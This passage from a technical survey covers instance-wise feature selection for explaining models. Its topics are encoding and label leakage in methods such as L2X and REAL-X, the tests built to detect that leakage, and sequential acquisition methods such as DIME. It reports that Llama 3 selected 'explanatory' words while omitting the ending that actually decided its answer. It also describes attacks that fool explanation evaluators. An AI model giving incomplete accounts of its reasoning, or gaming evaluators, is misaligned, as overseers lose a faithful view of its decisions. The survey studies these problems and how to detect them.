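|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 99%, 97%, 98% | 4%, 3%, 4% | 100% | 5 seconds |
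| REAL-X | 98%, 88%, 91% | 15%, 9%, 4% | 100% | 76 seconds |
| INVASE | 90%, 83%, 90% | 4%, 1%, 9% | about 51% | 79 minutes |
| L2X | 44%, 53%, 53% | 65%, 57%, 47% | about 58% | 3 seconds |

INVASE's low figures in the first column come almost entirely from errors on the control-flow feature. When Ellinson and colleagues corrected only those errors, INVASE found at least 99.8% of the relevant features. L2X was at a disadvantage because it always had to select five features, even though only three were relevant in half the cases in two of the tests.

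L2X also did badly on a simpler test, where only the product of two features mattered. It found 30% of the relevant features, while picking two of the 11 at random would find 18%. Chen and colleagues had reported that L2X was among the best methods on nearly the same problem, but they were explaining the output of a trained network, which gives a smoother signal than randomly drawn labels. This may explain part of the difference.

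Hide&Seek's lead was less consistent with real, strongly correlated features. Ellinson and colleagues generated artificial labels from the financial records of 30,000 credit card holders, so they knew which features each method should select. They scored the selections with F1, which penalizes both missed features and false selections, on a scale of 0 to 100. Hide&Seek scored 71 to 81 on the three tests with a control-flow feature, compared with 57 to 74 for INVASE and 52 to 66 for REAL-X. But on a test where the squares of the same four features always determined the label, Hide&Seek scored 67 and INVASE scored 100. The two methods predicted which customers actually defaulted about equally well, with an AUC of 0.770 for Hide&Seek and 0.771 for INVASE.

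Blending also hides some kinds of feature better than others. Noise obscures a continuous measurement, but a binary feature with a mask of 0.3 becomes 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1. Each value can arise in only one way, so the predictor could recover the original feature exactly, even though the feature counts as unselected. Ellinson and colleagues prove that unselected features can't leak information when the masks are strictly 0 or 1 and the replacement values fit the selected features. The version they trained meets neither condition. A user with binary features should therefore set every mask to 0 or 1 and check whether the predictions stay accurate.

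## When the choice of features itself reveals the prediction

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) limited L2X to one pixel per image of a handwritten digit. Its predictor identified the right digit 96.0% of the time, although the brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits. The selector, which receives the whole image, had learned to recognise the digit and encode it in the choice of pixel, and the predictor had learned to decode that choice. When the team evaluated the same pixels by their values alone, accuracy fell to 11.4%, barely better than guessing. Someone shown such an explanation might see one black pixel in the background and would learn nothing about what makes an image a 3.

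### Why joint training rewards a code

L2X and INVASE train the selector and predictor together to predict the label from few features. Information from the choice of features serves this goal as well as information from their values. Jethani and colleagues show that for methods that, like INVASE, penalize each selected feature, the best solution never selects more than one feature per case if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes. This is because a different feature can signal each class. For images of the ten digits, ten of the 784 pixels are enough. When labels are uncertain, the choice of features can also encode the selector's confidence. There are 307,721 ways to select at most two of 784 pixels, and each could represent a different set of probabilities for the ten digits.

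They also prove that the best solution leaves out control-flow features. If each value of a control-flow feature makes a different set of other features relevant, the selector can show only the relevant set, and the predictor can infer the control-flow feature from that set. Showing the control-flow feature too would increase the penalty for showing features without improving the prediction. In the chest-pain example, the explanation would show the cardiac imaging or the X-ray, but never the troponin level that determines which one is relevant.

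In the three-bit example, a faithful explanation shows two features, c and the bit that y follows. Jointly trained networks can get the same 0.531 bits from one feature by showing a when c = 1 and b when c = 0. Another code provides 0.531 bits with an average of half a feature per case, by showing a when y is probably 1 and nothing when y is probably 0. The predictor then uses only whether a is shown and ignores its value.

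Networks don't always find the most efficient code, but even a partial code can hide an important feature. Ellinson and colleagues give the example of a café whose profit depends on hot drinks in cold weather and iced drinks in warm weather, so temperature matters every day. But if the software replaces hidden features with 0, the selector can hide the temperature only on warm days, and the predictor learns that 0 means warm. Ellinson and colleagues derive a lower bound on the resulting error rate and find that actual error rates are often close to it.

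The same thing can happen with text. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, show a positive beer review for which the selector picked only a full stop. A full stop has nothing to do with the quality of a beer, but if the selector shows one only for positive reviews, the predictor learns to treat it as praise. (They describe the example as cherry-picked.)

Their experiment on how such codes begin is harder to interpret. They trained a selector to show 10% of each review without regard to the label, and a new predictor reached about 95% accuracy on these fragments in training. A predictor trained on full reviews was only about 58% accurate on the same fragments, so they contained little real evidence. But the new predictor did much worse on reviews it hadn't seen, which suggests that it had memorised fragments instead of learning a code. The danger is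 that a selector learning from such a predictor will tend to strengthen whatever accidental pattern the predictor relies on.

To fix this, Liu and colleagues train a third network, the attacker, to select words that make the predictor give the wrong label. The attacker can find full stops in negative reviews too, but real praise would be hard to find there. The predictor then learns to assign both labels equal probability when it sees the attacker's selections. In tests on six text datasets and two graph datasets, the method outperformed other recent methods.

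### Judging the values alone

Chen and colleagues evaluated L2X using post-hoc accuracy, which is measured by running the original model on only the selected features. That model has had no chance to learn to infer the prediction from the choice of features. But it was trained on complete reviews, so its output may be close to arbitrary when all but ten words of a review are hidden.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, show how easily someone can exploit this. They wrapped a film-review classifier in a program that detects whether the input is a full review or only part of one. The program returned the classifier's usual predictions for full reviews but switched to the other label when the highlighted words were missing. One common score measures how far the model's confidence falls when the highlighted words are removed. The wrapper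 raised this score from 0.18 to 0.89 for one standard explanation method and from 0.01 to 0.65 for words highlighted at random, without changing the predictions or explanations for full reviews.

Retraining a model on the masked cases familiarizes it with them but also lets it learn the code. Jethani and colleagues therefore train a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on randomly masked cases. They hide each feature by a coin flip, regardless of the case, so the pattern of hidden features is independent of the label. At best, the evaluator gives the true probability of the label given the visible values. In the three-bit example, given only a = 1, it assigns y = 1 a probability of 0.7, while a predictor that uses the code assigns 0.9.

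EVAL-X has to handle every possible subset of features with one model, which is difficult when there are many features. With 11 features, the team could check it by training a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets. EVAL-X's AUC was at most 0.027 lower than theirs, and it ranked the explanation methods in nearly the same order.

REAL-X uses the same random masking to train its own predictor, and trains its selector to do well with that predictor at a price per feature. For comparison, the team built BASE-X, which optimises in the same way but trains the selector and predictor jointly. The results on handwritten digits were:

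| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |

For each method, the team used the setting that selected the fewest pixels while staying within 5% of the accuracy of a model that used every pixel. L2X selected just one pixel because one was enough to encode its prediction. BASE-X signalled some 1s and 7s by selecting a few pixels or none.

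On three synthetic datasets with a control-flow feature, REAL-X selected that feature in every case. L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases, INVASE in 38% to 47% and BASE-X in 25% to 35%. Scoring each method with its own predictor would have missed the problem. On the first dataset, INVASE had a higher AUC than REAL-X when scored this way (0.803 vs. 0.782), but a lower one under EVAL-X (0.740 vs. 0.774). However, 11% of REAL-X's selections on that dataset were irrelevant features, compared with 1% of INVASE's.

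The team also tested the methods on chest X-rays, half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X, INVASE and BASE-X were each at least 73% accurate with their own predictors but only 52% to 54% accurate under EVAL-X, close to guessing. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods' selections for 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough to make the diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, BASE-X 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57. Since BASE-X differs from REAL-X mainly in its joint training, the gap between them probably comes from encoding. However, the rankings measure what would be enough for a doctor, which may not be what the predictor relied on.

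### A definition of encoding

Jethani and colleagues demonstrated encoding without defining it exactly. Puli and colleagues define it as a dependence between the label and the choice of features. For a set of features v, let E be 1 if the method selects exactly v and 0 otherwise. The explanation encodes if, for some selections that actually occur,

p(y | values of v, E = 1) ≠ p(y | values of v)

The rule that shows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0 encodes, because knowing which feature it selected changes the prediction. Someone who knows only that a = 1 should give y = 1 a probability of 0.7, but someone who also knows that the rule selected a can infer that c = 1 and should give y = 1 a probability of 0.9.

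Encoding occurs only if the visible values leave some doubt about which features the method would select and the selection adds information about the label. A choice that varies from case to case can therefore be harmless. Showing c and the bit that y follows doesn't encode, because anyone who sees c = 1 knows that the method would show a. The same is true of any method that chooses each feature using only the values it has already shown. Choosing between a and b with an unrelated coin flip doesn't encode either, though it makes a poor explanation.

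The definition also covers codes without a control-flow feature. A method could show a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when it isn't. Less obviously, it could show a word that suggests the right answer for the wrong reason. In the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", a method might show "terrible" because it is a more reliable sign of a bad review than "not great", even though it describes the day. Puli and colleagues also construct a network whose largest attention weight encodes a control-flow feature, although people often read that weight as a sign of what the network is using.

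A master's thesis by Karner (2026), *Information Theory for Personalised Explainable AI*, measures how much information the choice contributes. It splits the information in an explanation into a part from the visible values and a part from the choice:

I(explanation;Y) = average of log₂ [ p(y|x_S) / p(y) ] + I(S;Y|X_S)

For the rule that shows a or b, this is 0.531 = 0.363 + 0.168 bits. Karner also traces the gap in L2X's theorem to one step in the proof, which uses the probability of the visible values when it should use the joint probability of those values and the choice.

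### Which tests detect it

Puli and colleagues set two standards for tests that score explanations. A test is a weak detector if it never gives its highest score to an encoding explanation, and a strong detector if it scores every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one.

By their account, two earlier tests, ROAR (remove and retrain) and FRESH, are not even weak detectors. Both remove the selected features, measure how well a model can predict the label from the rest, and score the explanation higher when the predictions are worse. Suppose the rule shows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0. In either case, removing the feature shown leaves c and the other feature, which are useless for predicting the label. The rule therefore gets a perfect score without ever showing c.

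EVAL-X is a weak detector if its score is the average log probability it gives to the correct label. An explanation can reach the highest possible score only if its visible values support the same prediction as the full case. But with a limit of one feature, no explanation of the three-bit data can reach that score, and an encoding one comes closest:

| Explanation | Encodes? | EVAL-X score (nats) |
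|---|---|---|
| c and the bit that y follows | no | −0.33 |
| a when c = 1, b when c = 0 | yes | −0.44 |
| always a | no | −0.61 |
| always c | no | −0.69 |

The code improves the score even though the evaluator can't decode it, because a matches y in 90% of the cases where the rule shows a, but in only 70% of cases overall.

Measuring accuracy instead of log probability makes the test even weaker. When the evaluator is given a = 1, its best prediction is y = 1, which is correct 90% of the time under the encoding rule, as often as with all three features. The AUC is also the same, at 0.90. Jethani and colleagues reported accuracy and AUC, so their results are good evidence against codes like L2X's single pixel but can't rule out that a control-flow feature is missing.

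### How a tight limit brings the code back

REAL-X trains its selector to do well with a predictor like EVAL-X, so it has the same weakness. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one feature in two simulations much like the three-bit example, it followed the encoding rule on at least 80% of inputs. In an image test where it could select only one of four patches, it followed the encoding rule on every image in the dataset.

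Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X among the methods that avoid leakage. In the synthetic tests it selected the control-flow feature every time, but it could select as many features as it needed. A high penalty per feature can have the same effect as a strict limit. When a = 1 and b = 0, a penalty high enough to reduce the selection to only a for c = 1 also reduces it to only b for c = 0, so the selection again reveals c.

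Karner proposes maximising only the information that comes from the visible values, and describes the resulting explanations as provably free of encoding. The three-bit example contradicts this claim. With one feature allowed, that information is 0.363 bits for the encoding rule and 0.119 bits for always showing a, so maximising it favours the encoding rule. Karner's experiments couldn't detect this because they tested whether a model could predict the output from the choice of features alone. In the three-bit example, the choice reveals only c, which gives no information about y without the value of a or b.

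The experiments raise another doubt about REAL-X's approach. On linear models with 16 features, L2X's choice of features was highly predictive of the output whenever the explanation was too small to include features accounting for half of the output's variance. Training the predictor first on random subsets of features, as REAL-X does, didn't make the choice significantly less predictive, and Karner couldn't determine why.

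Hide&Seek's random replacement values don't solve the problem of tight limits either. In the three-bit example, coin flips are perfect replacements, but the choice of feature still carries information. Suppose the selector shows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, and coin flips replace the other two bits. The predictor's input doesn't show whether a or b is real, but if both appear as 1, the real one must be 1, so y = 1 has a probability of 0.9. With a limit of one feature, this encoding rule would therefore still score higher than always showing a, because it gives the predictor 0.266 bits on average instead of 0.119.

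### Subtracting a penalty for encoding

Puli and colleagues' own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X score − α × average of I(E;y | visible values)

The information term in the penalty is 0 exactly when the explanation doesn't encode, and it is 0.102 nats for the rule that shows a or b. With α at 20, the value the team used throughout, the penalty lowers the rule's score from −0.44 to −2.48.

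A non-encoding explanation can't score below the negative of the label's entropy, because the feature values it selects predict the label at least as well as using no features would. For a balanced binary label this limit is −0.69 nats, so a lower score indicates encoding even without another explanation to compare it with.

The team tested this on images made of two coloured patches and two animal photographs. If the colour was blue, the label was the animal at the top, and if it was red, the label was the animal at the bottom. Higher scores are better in every column:

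| What the explanation shows | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the colour and the animal it points to | no | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| always the bottom animal | no | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| only the animal the colour points to | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| the patch that best supports the full prediction | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| the top or bottom colour patch, depending on the label | yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

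Only STRIPE-X ranks both non-encoding explanations above all three encoding ones. ROAR gives two encoding explanations the same score as the best non-encoding one, and EVAL-X scores those two above the explanation that always shows the bottom animal.

STRIPE-X depends on the choice of α. Its underlying theorem shows that for any encoding explanation, a large enough α pushes its score below those of the non-encoding ones. The required α grows as the encoding gets weaker, so no fixed α works for every encoding explanation. At α = 20, an explanation with 0.005 nats of encoding loses only 0.1 from its score.

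A large α also magnifies estimation errors. The best non-encoding explanation in the table should have had no penalty, but it lost 0.04 because the networks that estimate the penalty were slightly inaccurate. An error of just over 0.004 nats would have pushed the score of the explanation that always shows the bottom animal below −0.69, and it would have been wrongly labeled as encoding.

### Words selected by a language model

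Puli and colleagues also applied STRIPE-X to explanations from Meta's Llama 3 language model. They generated 10,000 short reviews that each described the writer's day with one adjective and a film with another. Each review ended with either "that is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives, so the ending was a control-flow feature. Llama 3 had to give the sentiment about the film and select the words that mattered.

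For the five most common selections, the score was −2.78, far below the limit of −0.69. The selected words had an EVAL-X score of −0.497, and the penalty accounted for the rest. The selections themselves are more convincing evidence than the score, which depends on α. In over 70% of cases, Llama 3 selected the adjective that described the film but left out the ending. When a review called the day resplendent and the film hollow, it selected only "hollow", and when the ending switched which adjective described the film, it selected "resplendent". Llama 3 evidently used the ending to decide which adjective to show.

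The prompt may have contributed to this. Its instructions were to include all the words the model had looked at, but also to select "as few words as possible", and leaving out the ending follows the second instruction but not the first. The result dates from November 2024 and covers one model and one artificial kind of review. Language models have changed greatly since then, so the result is weak evidence of how often current models leave out such words.

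### Fooling the evaluator

Hsia and colleagues found that an explanation can pass EVAL-X while depending only on the predicted label. If a classifier rated a film review as negative, they gave EVAL-X the words in it that were most typical of negative reviews in the training data. EVAL-X's accuracy was 83.7% with ten words and 92.4% with 100, close to the classifier's own 92.5%. Jethani and colleagues had written that encoding would show up as a sharp drop in accuracy. Hsia and colleagues took this to mean a 10% drop, so both explanations passed. In a second attack, they trained four imitations of EVAL-X and searched each review for words that made the imitations predict the desired label. With 100 such words, EVAL-X's accuracy was 91.0%.

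This need not contradict the proof that EVAL-X is a weak detector, because the proof assumes a perfect evaluator and a score based on log probabilities, while Hsia and colleagues measured the accuracy and AUC of a trained evaluator. Puli and colleagues accept that a trained evaluator's mistakes can be exploited. In their example, the evaluator wrongly treats one irrelevant feature as conclusive evidence for one label and another as conclusive evidence for the opposite label, and an explanation of pure noise gets a perfect score.

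The word lists are also less absurd than L2X's single pixel, because words typical of negative reviews are evidence that a review is negative. That makes them a reasonable data explanation but not a model explanation, since they use nothing about the classifier except its final answer. An evaluator trained on the real labels can't distinguish the two kinds of explanation.

An explanation that depends on the actual label, and not just on the input, can appear to beat the best possible model. Suppose a method shows whichever of a and b agrees with y. When a and b differ, the visible bit always equals y, and when they are the same, it equals y 90% of the time. Guessing that y equals the visible bit is then right 95% of the time, though no model can exceed 90% even with all three features. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call this label leakage. They found signs of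 it in methods that score features for one class, where predictions were better from the selected features than from all of them. An evaluator that works better with fewer features could produce the same pattern, but the evaluator's estimated errors were too small to explain most of the gap. Methods that score features by their effect on the probabilities of all the classes showed no leakage.

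## Choosing features one at a time for each instance

L2X, INVASE and REAL-X can encode because their selectors receive the whole case before selecting features. By contrast, a doctor investigating chest pain starts with little information, orders a test, uses the result to choose the next one, and stops when the diagnosis is clear enough or the budget runs out. Researchers call the machine-learning version of this procedure dynamic feature selection, or active feature acquisition.

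Many methods learn what to reveal by reinforcement learning, the kind of trial-and-error training that INVASE uses. A simpler approach, based on mutual information, is greedy. At each step it reveals the feature with the largest

I(Y; Xᵢ | x_S)

where x_S stands for the values revealed so far. Forward selection, which picks one subset for everyone, averages a similar score over all the values that the selected features could take. Dynamic selection uses this patient's actual results, so two patients can get different tests. In the three-bit example, once c turns out to be 1, a offers 0.531 bits about y and b offers none. If c is 0, it is the other way round. Averaged over both values of c, a and b offer 0.266 bits each, and a fixed subset has no reason to prefer either.

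### Estimating what the next feature will add

Calculating exactly how informative each hidden feature is requires the probabilities of both that feature and the label, given the visible features. Some earlier methods trained a generative model to simulate the hidden values, but such models are difficult to train well and slow to use. Covert, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection*, avoid modelling the inputs. They train one network to pick the next feature from the values revealed so far, and another to predict the label once that feature is added. Both networks learn by reducing the prediction loss after that single step. With perfect training, the first network always picks the most informative feature, but it doesn't estimate how informative that feature is. Such an estimate would help in deciding when to stop.

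*Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (Gadgil, Covert and Lee, 2023) presents DIME, a method that estimates conditional mutual information using two networks. The predictor gives label probabilities from any partial set of features. For each hidden feature, the value network estimates how much revealing it would reduce the predictor's log loss. During training, the method reveals a feature, measures the actual reduction, and adjusts the value network to reduce the squared error of its estimate.

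The value network's squared error is lowest when its forecast equals the average fall in the predictor's loss from adding a feature. If the predictor gives the true probabilities, its average loss is H(Y|x_S) before the new feature is added and H(Y|x_S,Xᵢ) after. The difference is the conditional mutual information, I(Y;Xᵢ|x_S), so a perfectly trained value network outputs this quantity.

Suppose the method has revealed a = 1 in the three-bit example and now reveals c:

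| c | y | Probability | Loss before (bits) | Loss after (bits) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.515 | 0.152 | 0.363 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.737 | 3.322 | −1.585 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.515 | 1 | −0.485 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.737 | 1 | 0.737 |

In 30% of cases c makes the prediction worse, but the weighted average fall is 0.147 bits, which equals the information c adds when a = 1.

An imperfect predictor makes the forecast too high or too low, depending on whether its errors are larger before or after the new feature is revealed. A linear predictor can't use c, for example, so revealing c never reduces its loss, and the value network would learn to assign c no value at any step.

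Gadgil and colleagues consider stopping when the budget is spent, when the remaining uncertainty falls below a threshold, or when no feature offers enough information per unit of cost. They point out that the best policy under a limit on average cost does at least as well as the best policy under the same limit for every patient, because any policy that meets the limit for each patient also meets it on average. It makes sense to stop early for a patient whose condition no test will resolve, but a confidence threshold keeps the tests going. In the three-bit example, a threshold of 0.4 bits would make the method reveal all three features every time, because the random flips in y always leave 0.469 bits of uncertainty.

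### How well it predicts

Covert and colleagues tested their method on six tabular datasets, three of them from emergency medicine, and averaged the AUC over budgets of one to ten features. Their method had the highest average on all six. On a 100-point scale, it beat the best fixed subset by between 0.1 points (for diabetes) and 3.3 points (for predicting whether a patient would respond to fluids). The other three dynamic methods did worse than the best fixed subset on every dataset, so choosing features for each case helps only if the networks learn to do it well.

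Gadgil and colleagues compared DIME with seven methods, including mRMR and the one from Covert and colleagues, on predicting which emergency patients would need help breathing and on predicting dementia within three years. DIME had the highest AUC on both tasks when it used information per unit of cost to decide when to stop. On handwritten digits, it passed 90% accuracy with an average of about ten of the 784 pixels. Gadgil and colleagues also ran the medical tasks with realistic costs. An emergency physician estimated the costs for the breathing task, and those for the dementia task were mostly the time each test takes. DIME predicted better for the same total cost when it used the true costs in both training and selection.

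### Why the choice of features doesn't encode

L2X could identify digits from one pixel only because its choice of pixel revealed the digit. DIME's choice of ten pixels cannot add any information about the digit beyond what the values of those pixels provide.

If a method starts every case with the same feature and bases each later step, including the decision to stop, only on values it has already revealed, then knowing which features it chose adds nothing about y beyond what their values provide. Anyone who has the method and the final features with their values can replay the selection. They look up the first feature's value, work out which feature came next, and continue until the method stops, without needing any hidden values. The visible values therefore determine that the method would choose exactly these features. If the method makes random choices, the selection still adds nothing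 about y, provided that the probabilities depend only on the visible values.

In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) define leakage as information that the choice of features carries about the label or the hidden features. They prove a more general result, that a selector has no leakage exactly when the probability of choosing a set of features depends only on the values in that set. Their sequential method, SUWR, meets this condition.

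The argument fails if any step uses a hidden value. A method that checks c, keeps it hidden and shows a or b depending on its value is the encoding rule described earlier. Less obviously, a tool might stop as soon as its partial prediction matches that of a model with access to every feature, and stopping then reveals something about the full prediction. Editing the result can also introduce encoding. If a method reveals c and then a, and the display drops c because c alone is uninformative, the remaining selection encodes c. DIME can also use free background information, such as a patient's age, from the start. An explanation has to include that information, or the choice of tests could encode it.

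Avoiding leakage limits how much information the selection can provide about y, because the first choice can't depend on the case. In the three-bit example with a limit of one feature, a selection that avoids encoding can provide at most 0.119 bits about y, while the encoding rule provides 0.531.

Oosterhuis and colleagues used such limits to test other methods. On a problem with ten binary features, they calculated the best predictions possible without leakage for each average number of selected features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all exceeded this limit, so all four leaked. TabNet predicted perfectly from two features, although the label depended on all ten. SUWR came close to the limit without passing it. In a separate test with 11 features, SUWR selected the control-flow feature in every case.

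They also conjecture that, when every combination of feature values can occur, sequential selection is the only kind without leakage. A selector for three coin flips is a counterexample. It shows the first and second flips, the second and third, or the third and first if that pair is 0 and 1 in that order, and it shows all three flips if they are equal. Exactly one of these conditions holds in every case, and each depends only on the flips shown, so there is no leakage. But no flip appears in every selection, so a sequential method has no flip it could choose first. A selector with access to the whole case can avoid encoding, though its design doesn't guarantee that it will.

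### What the greedy rule costs

In the three-bit example, greedy selection starts with a or b, as forward selection does. Suppose it reveals a first. Then b and c tie. If it takes c next, it can stop when c = 1 but needs b when c = 0. If it takes b next, it can stop when a and b agree but needs c when they don't. Either way it uses 2.5 features on average, while a method that starts with c always needs two.

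The loss is greater under a strict budget of two features. Greedy selection then reaches 70% accuracy, no better than a fixed pair, while starting with c reaches 90%. Greedy selection can also stop too soon. If it requires at least 0.2 bits per feature, it reveals nothing, because no feature provides that much at first, even though c and the bit that y follows together average 0.266 bits per feature.

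Lowering the cost of c doesn't help either, since 0 bits divided by any cost is still 0. If a troponin blood test by itself gave no information about whether a patient will die, a greedy method would order a scan first, even though the troponin result would show which scan to order.

In *Stochastic Encodings for Active Feature Acquisition*, Norcliffe, Lee and colleagues (2025) analyse a noiseless version in which an indicator determines which of d bits gives the label. Greedy selection needs 3 − 1/d features on average and the best method needs two, so the difference is always less than one feature. The difference can be much larger when each value of the control-flow feature makes a whole group of features relevant. In *AFABench*, Schütz, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a test in which one feature determines which block of ten others is informative. By their theorem, with five blocks, greedy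 selection needs 8.9 features on average and the best method needs 3.25.

When there are more than two labels, greedy selection can also choose a test that reduces uncertainty more but leaves the most likely label less probable. Norcliffe and colleagues compare probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% with probabilities of 70%, 15% and 15%. The first set has less uncertainty (1 bit against 1.18), so a greedy method selects a test that produces it over one that produces the second. But a doctor who has to name one diagnosis would be right 70% of the time with the second set, rather than 50% with the first.

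### Looking further ahead

To fix the problem with the indicator, Norcliffe and colleagues suggest scoring a feature by what it would add if all the others were known, averaged over their possible values. They prove that this gives the best strategy in the indicator problem, but with only two bits the proof depends on a favourable tie-break. In the three-bit example, a, b and c all score 0.266, so the method would pick c first only by luck. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (2025) adds that averaging over these hidden values ignores the cost of acquiring the features.

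The exact average is impractical, so their method, SEFA, approximates the idea. It turns each feature into a set of random internal variables, samples many possible values for them, and measures how sensitive the predicted probabilities are to each feature's variables. They tested it on three problems with 11 features, one of which determined which others mattered. The table gives the average number of features each method revealed before it had found all the relevant ones:

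| Method | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest possible | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| SEFA | 4.02 | 4.10 | 5.08 |
| DIME | 4.08 | 4.58 | 5.67 |
| Covert and colleagues | 4.57 | 4.48 | 5.59 |
| One fixed order for all cases | 6.01 | 6.00 | 8.00 |

The greedy methods used at most 0.7 more features than necessary, a much smaller excess than selecting features in a fixed order produced. On real data, SEFA's lead over DIME was often small. SEFA's average AUC was 0.919 against DIME's 0.907 on a bank's marketing data, and 0.957 against 0.951 on particle physics data.

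The broader comparison by Schütz and colleagues also suggests that greedy selection is a serious handicap on few real datasets. When methods could choose when to stop, the greedy ones were often among the best. A method that looks ahead without reinforcement learning did better than these on some datasets, including a clinical trial and images of clothing. Methods based on reinforcement learning can in principle learn to reveal a control-flow feature first, but their training was unstable. In the test with five blocks, only one of the four methods whose choices the team displayed learned to pick that feature consistently, though not always first.

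*When Does Synergy Help Active Feature Acquisition?* (Li, Bouma and Dhali, 2026) presents SynAFA, a method that scores pairs of features as well as single ones. In simulations where two features mattered only together, SynAFA was 7.7 percentage points more accurate on average than three alternatives when the budget covered both features. When it didn't, SynAFA often acquired only one of the two and did 5 to 6 points worse. Checking that the budget covered both removed this disadvantage.

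Pair scores wouldn't solve the three-bit example, though. When a pair scores highest, SynAFA first reveals whichever member is more informative alone, so it would start with a or b. With equal costs and enough budget, it would then reveal all three features every time. Its scores take into account only one known feature at a time, so they don't reflect that c is useless when a and b agree. On hospital data SynAFA did well with five features, but removing the pair scores didn't change that advantage. On the particle physics data it did significantly worse in 22 of 24 comparisons.

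The best method may also depend on how many features can be acquired. On the same kind of physics data, *BRiG-AFA* (2026), which plans beyond the next step, was less accurate than a one-step method when using two or four features but more accurate when using eight or 16. When training data is lacking, *Zero-Shot Active Feature Acquisition via LLM-Elicitation* (2026) applies the greedy criterion using knowledge drawn from a language model.

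### What the path explains

The order in which a method reveals features records how it reached its prediction. When a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, a greedy method might reveal b, then c, then a. The probability that y = 1 would go from 50% to 30%, back to 50% and then to 90%. The method reveals b even though y doesn't depend on it here, because whether b matters depends on c, which hadn't been revealed yet. A method that starts with c would reach the same 90% without b, and its order would be an equally accurate record of a different procedure.

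Oosterhuis and colleagues show paths of this kind for images of clothing. SUWR recognised a bag from four small patches, three on its edges and one empty patch at the top. A person might not have chosen the empty patch, but the predictor received only these four. The path shows what information the predictor had at each step, but not how the network turned that information into probabilities or why it selected one patch over another.

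Choosing features sequentially does not explain a separate model. Suppose a hospital uses a model that takes every test result at once. A sequential method trained on that model's outputs would find a few test results that are enough to predict those outputs, but the model may not use those results. If the model uses only feature a and the data include a perfect copy of it, the method could choose the copy, predict the model's output correctly and stop without choosing a.

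## What per-instance scores leave out as explanations

Like sequential selection, any score that depends only on a model's inputs and outputs in real cases can pick a copy of an input instead of the input the model uses, however much data the analyst has.

### Two models with identical scores

Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. A hospital's database might contain such a pair because two departments record the same test result. Model A outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. Model B outputs x₂ and ignores x₁. The argument runs as follows:

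1. A mutual-information score depends only on how often each combination of inputs and output occurs.
2. With either model, both inputs and the output are all 0 half the time and all 1 the other half.
3. Both models therefore get the same scores, whatever the formula.
4. The models use different inputs, so the scores can't show which input a model uses.

The table gives the scores in bits for a case where both inputs are 1. The last row breaks the tie because it also depends on how the models behave in cases that never occur.

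| Score | Model A: x₁, x₂ | Model B: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Each input alone | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| What each adds to the other | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley values, conditional draws | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Shapley values, independent draws | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The difference between the models matters when the data changes. If one department stops recording the result and the software fills its column with zeros, one model fails while the other is unaffected.

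Near-copies are easier to tell apart in principle than exact copies. If x₂ differs from x₁ in 1% of cases, x₂ still has 0.919 bits of information about Model A's output, but none of it is new once x₁ is known. Since x₁ still adds 0.081 bits when x₂ is known, a conditional score can identify the right input. But only the cases where the two inputs differ provide evidence for this, and 37% of samples of 100 contain no such cases.

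### Changing the inputs

An obvious way to tell the two models apart is to intervene on an input. Setting x₁ to 0 while leaving x₂ at 1 changes Model A's output but not Model B's. Drawing feature values independently repeats this kind of intervention many times.

The drawback, as with independent draws, is that such an input never appeared in the training data. Two more models, C and D, also agree with A and B on every real case. C outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and D outputs 1 if at least one of them is. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 changes C's output but not D's, so changing one input at a time would suggest that C depends on both inputs and D on neither. Chance in training determines which of the four models the hospital gets, and therefore which explanation it gets.

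Whether this is a problem depends on the user. An engineer who worries about broken sensors needs to know how the model treats impossible inputs. A doctor who asks why a patient got a high risk score might reasonably object to an answer that depends on patients who can't exist.

### Information and causal influence

The input x₂ provides a full bit of information about Model A's output but has no influence on it. With exclusive-or, neither input is informative alone, but changing either one always changes the output. Conditioning on the other input corrects this mismatch between information and influence for exclusive-or, but not for identical inputs.

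A feature's influence on a model's prediction also differs from its influence on the outcome being predicted. If a model predicts a disease from a patient's prescriptions, deleting a prescription from the record may change the prediction, but it won't change whether the patient has the disease.

Two papers try to build causal influence into instance-wise selection. Panda, Kancheti and Balasubramanian (2021), in *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation*, look for the k patches of an image with the largest

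I(X_S; Y | all other patches)

where Y is the classifier's output. L2X asks how much the selected patches reveal by themselves, while this score asks how much is lost without them. The selector trains much as L2X's does, but it has no predictor of its own. To estimate the score, the method sets the selected patches to 0 and runs the original classifier on what remains.

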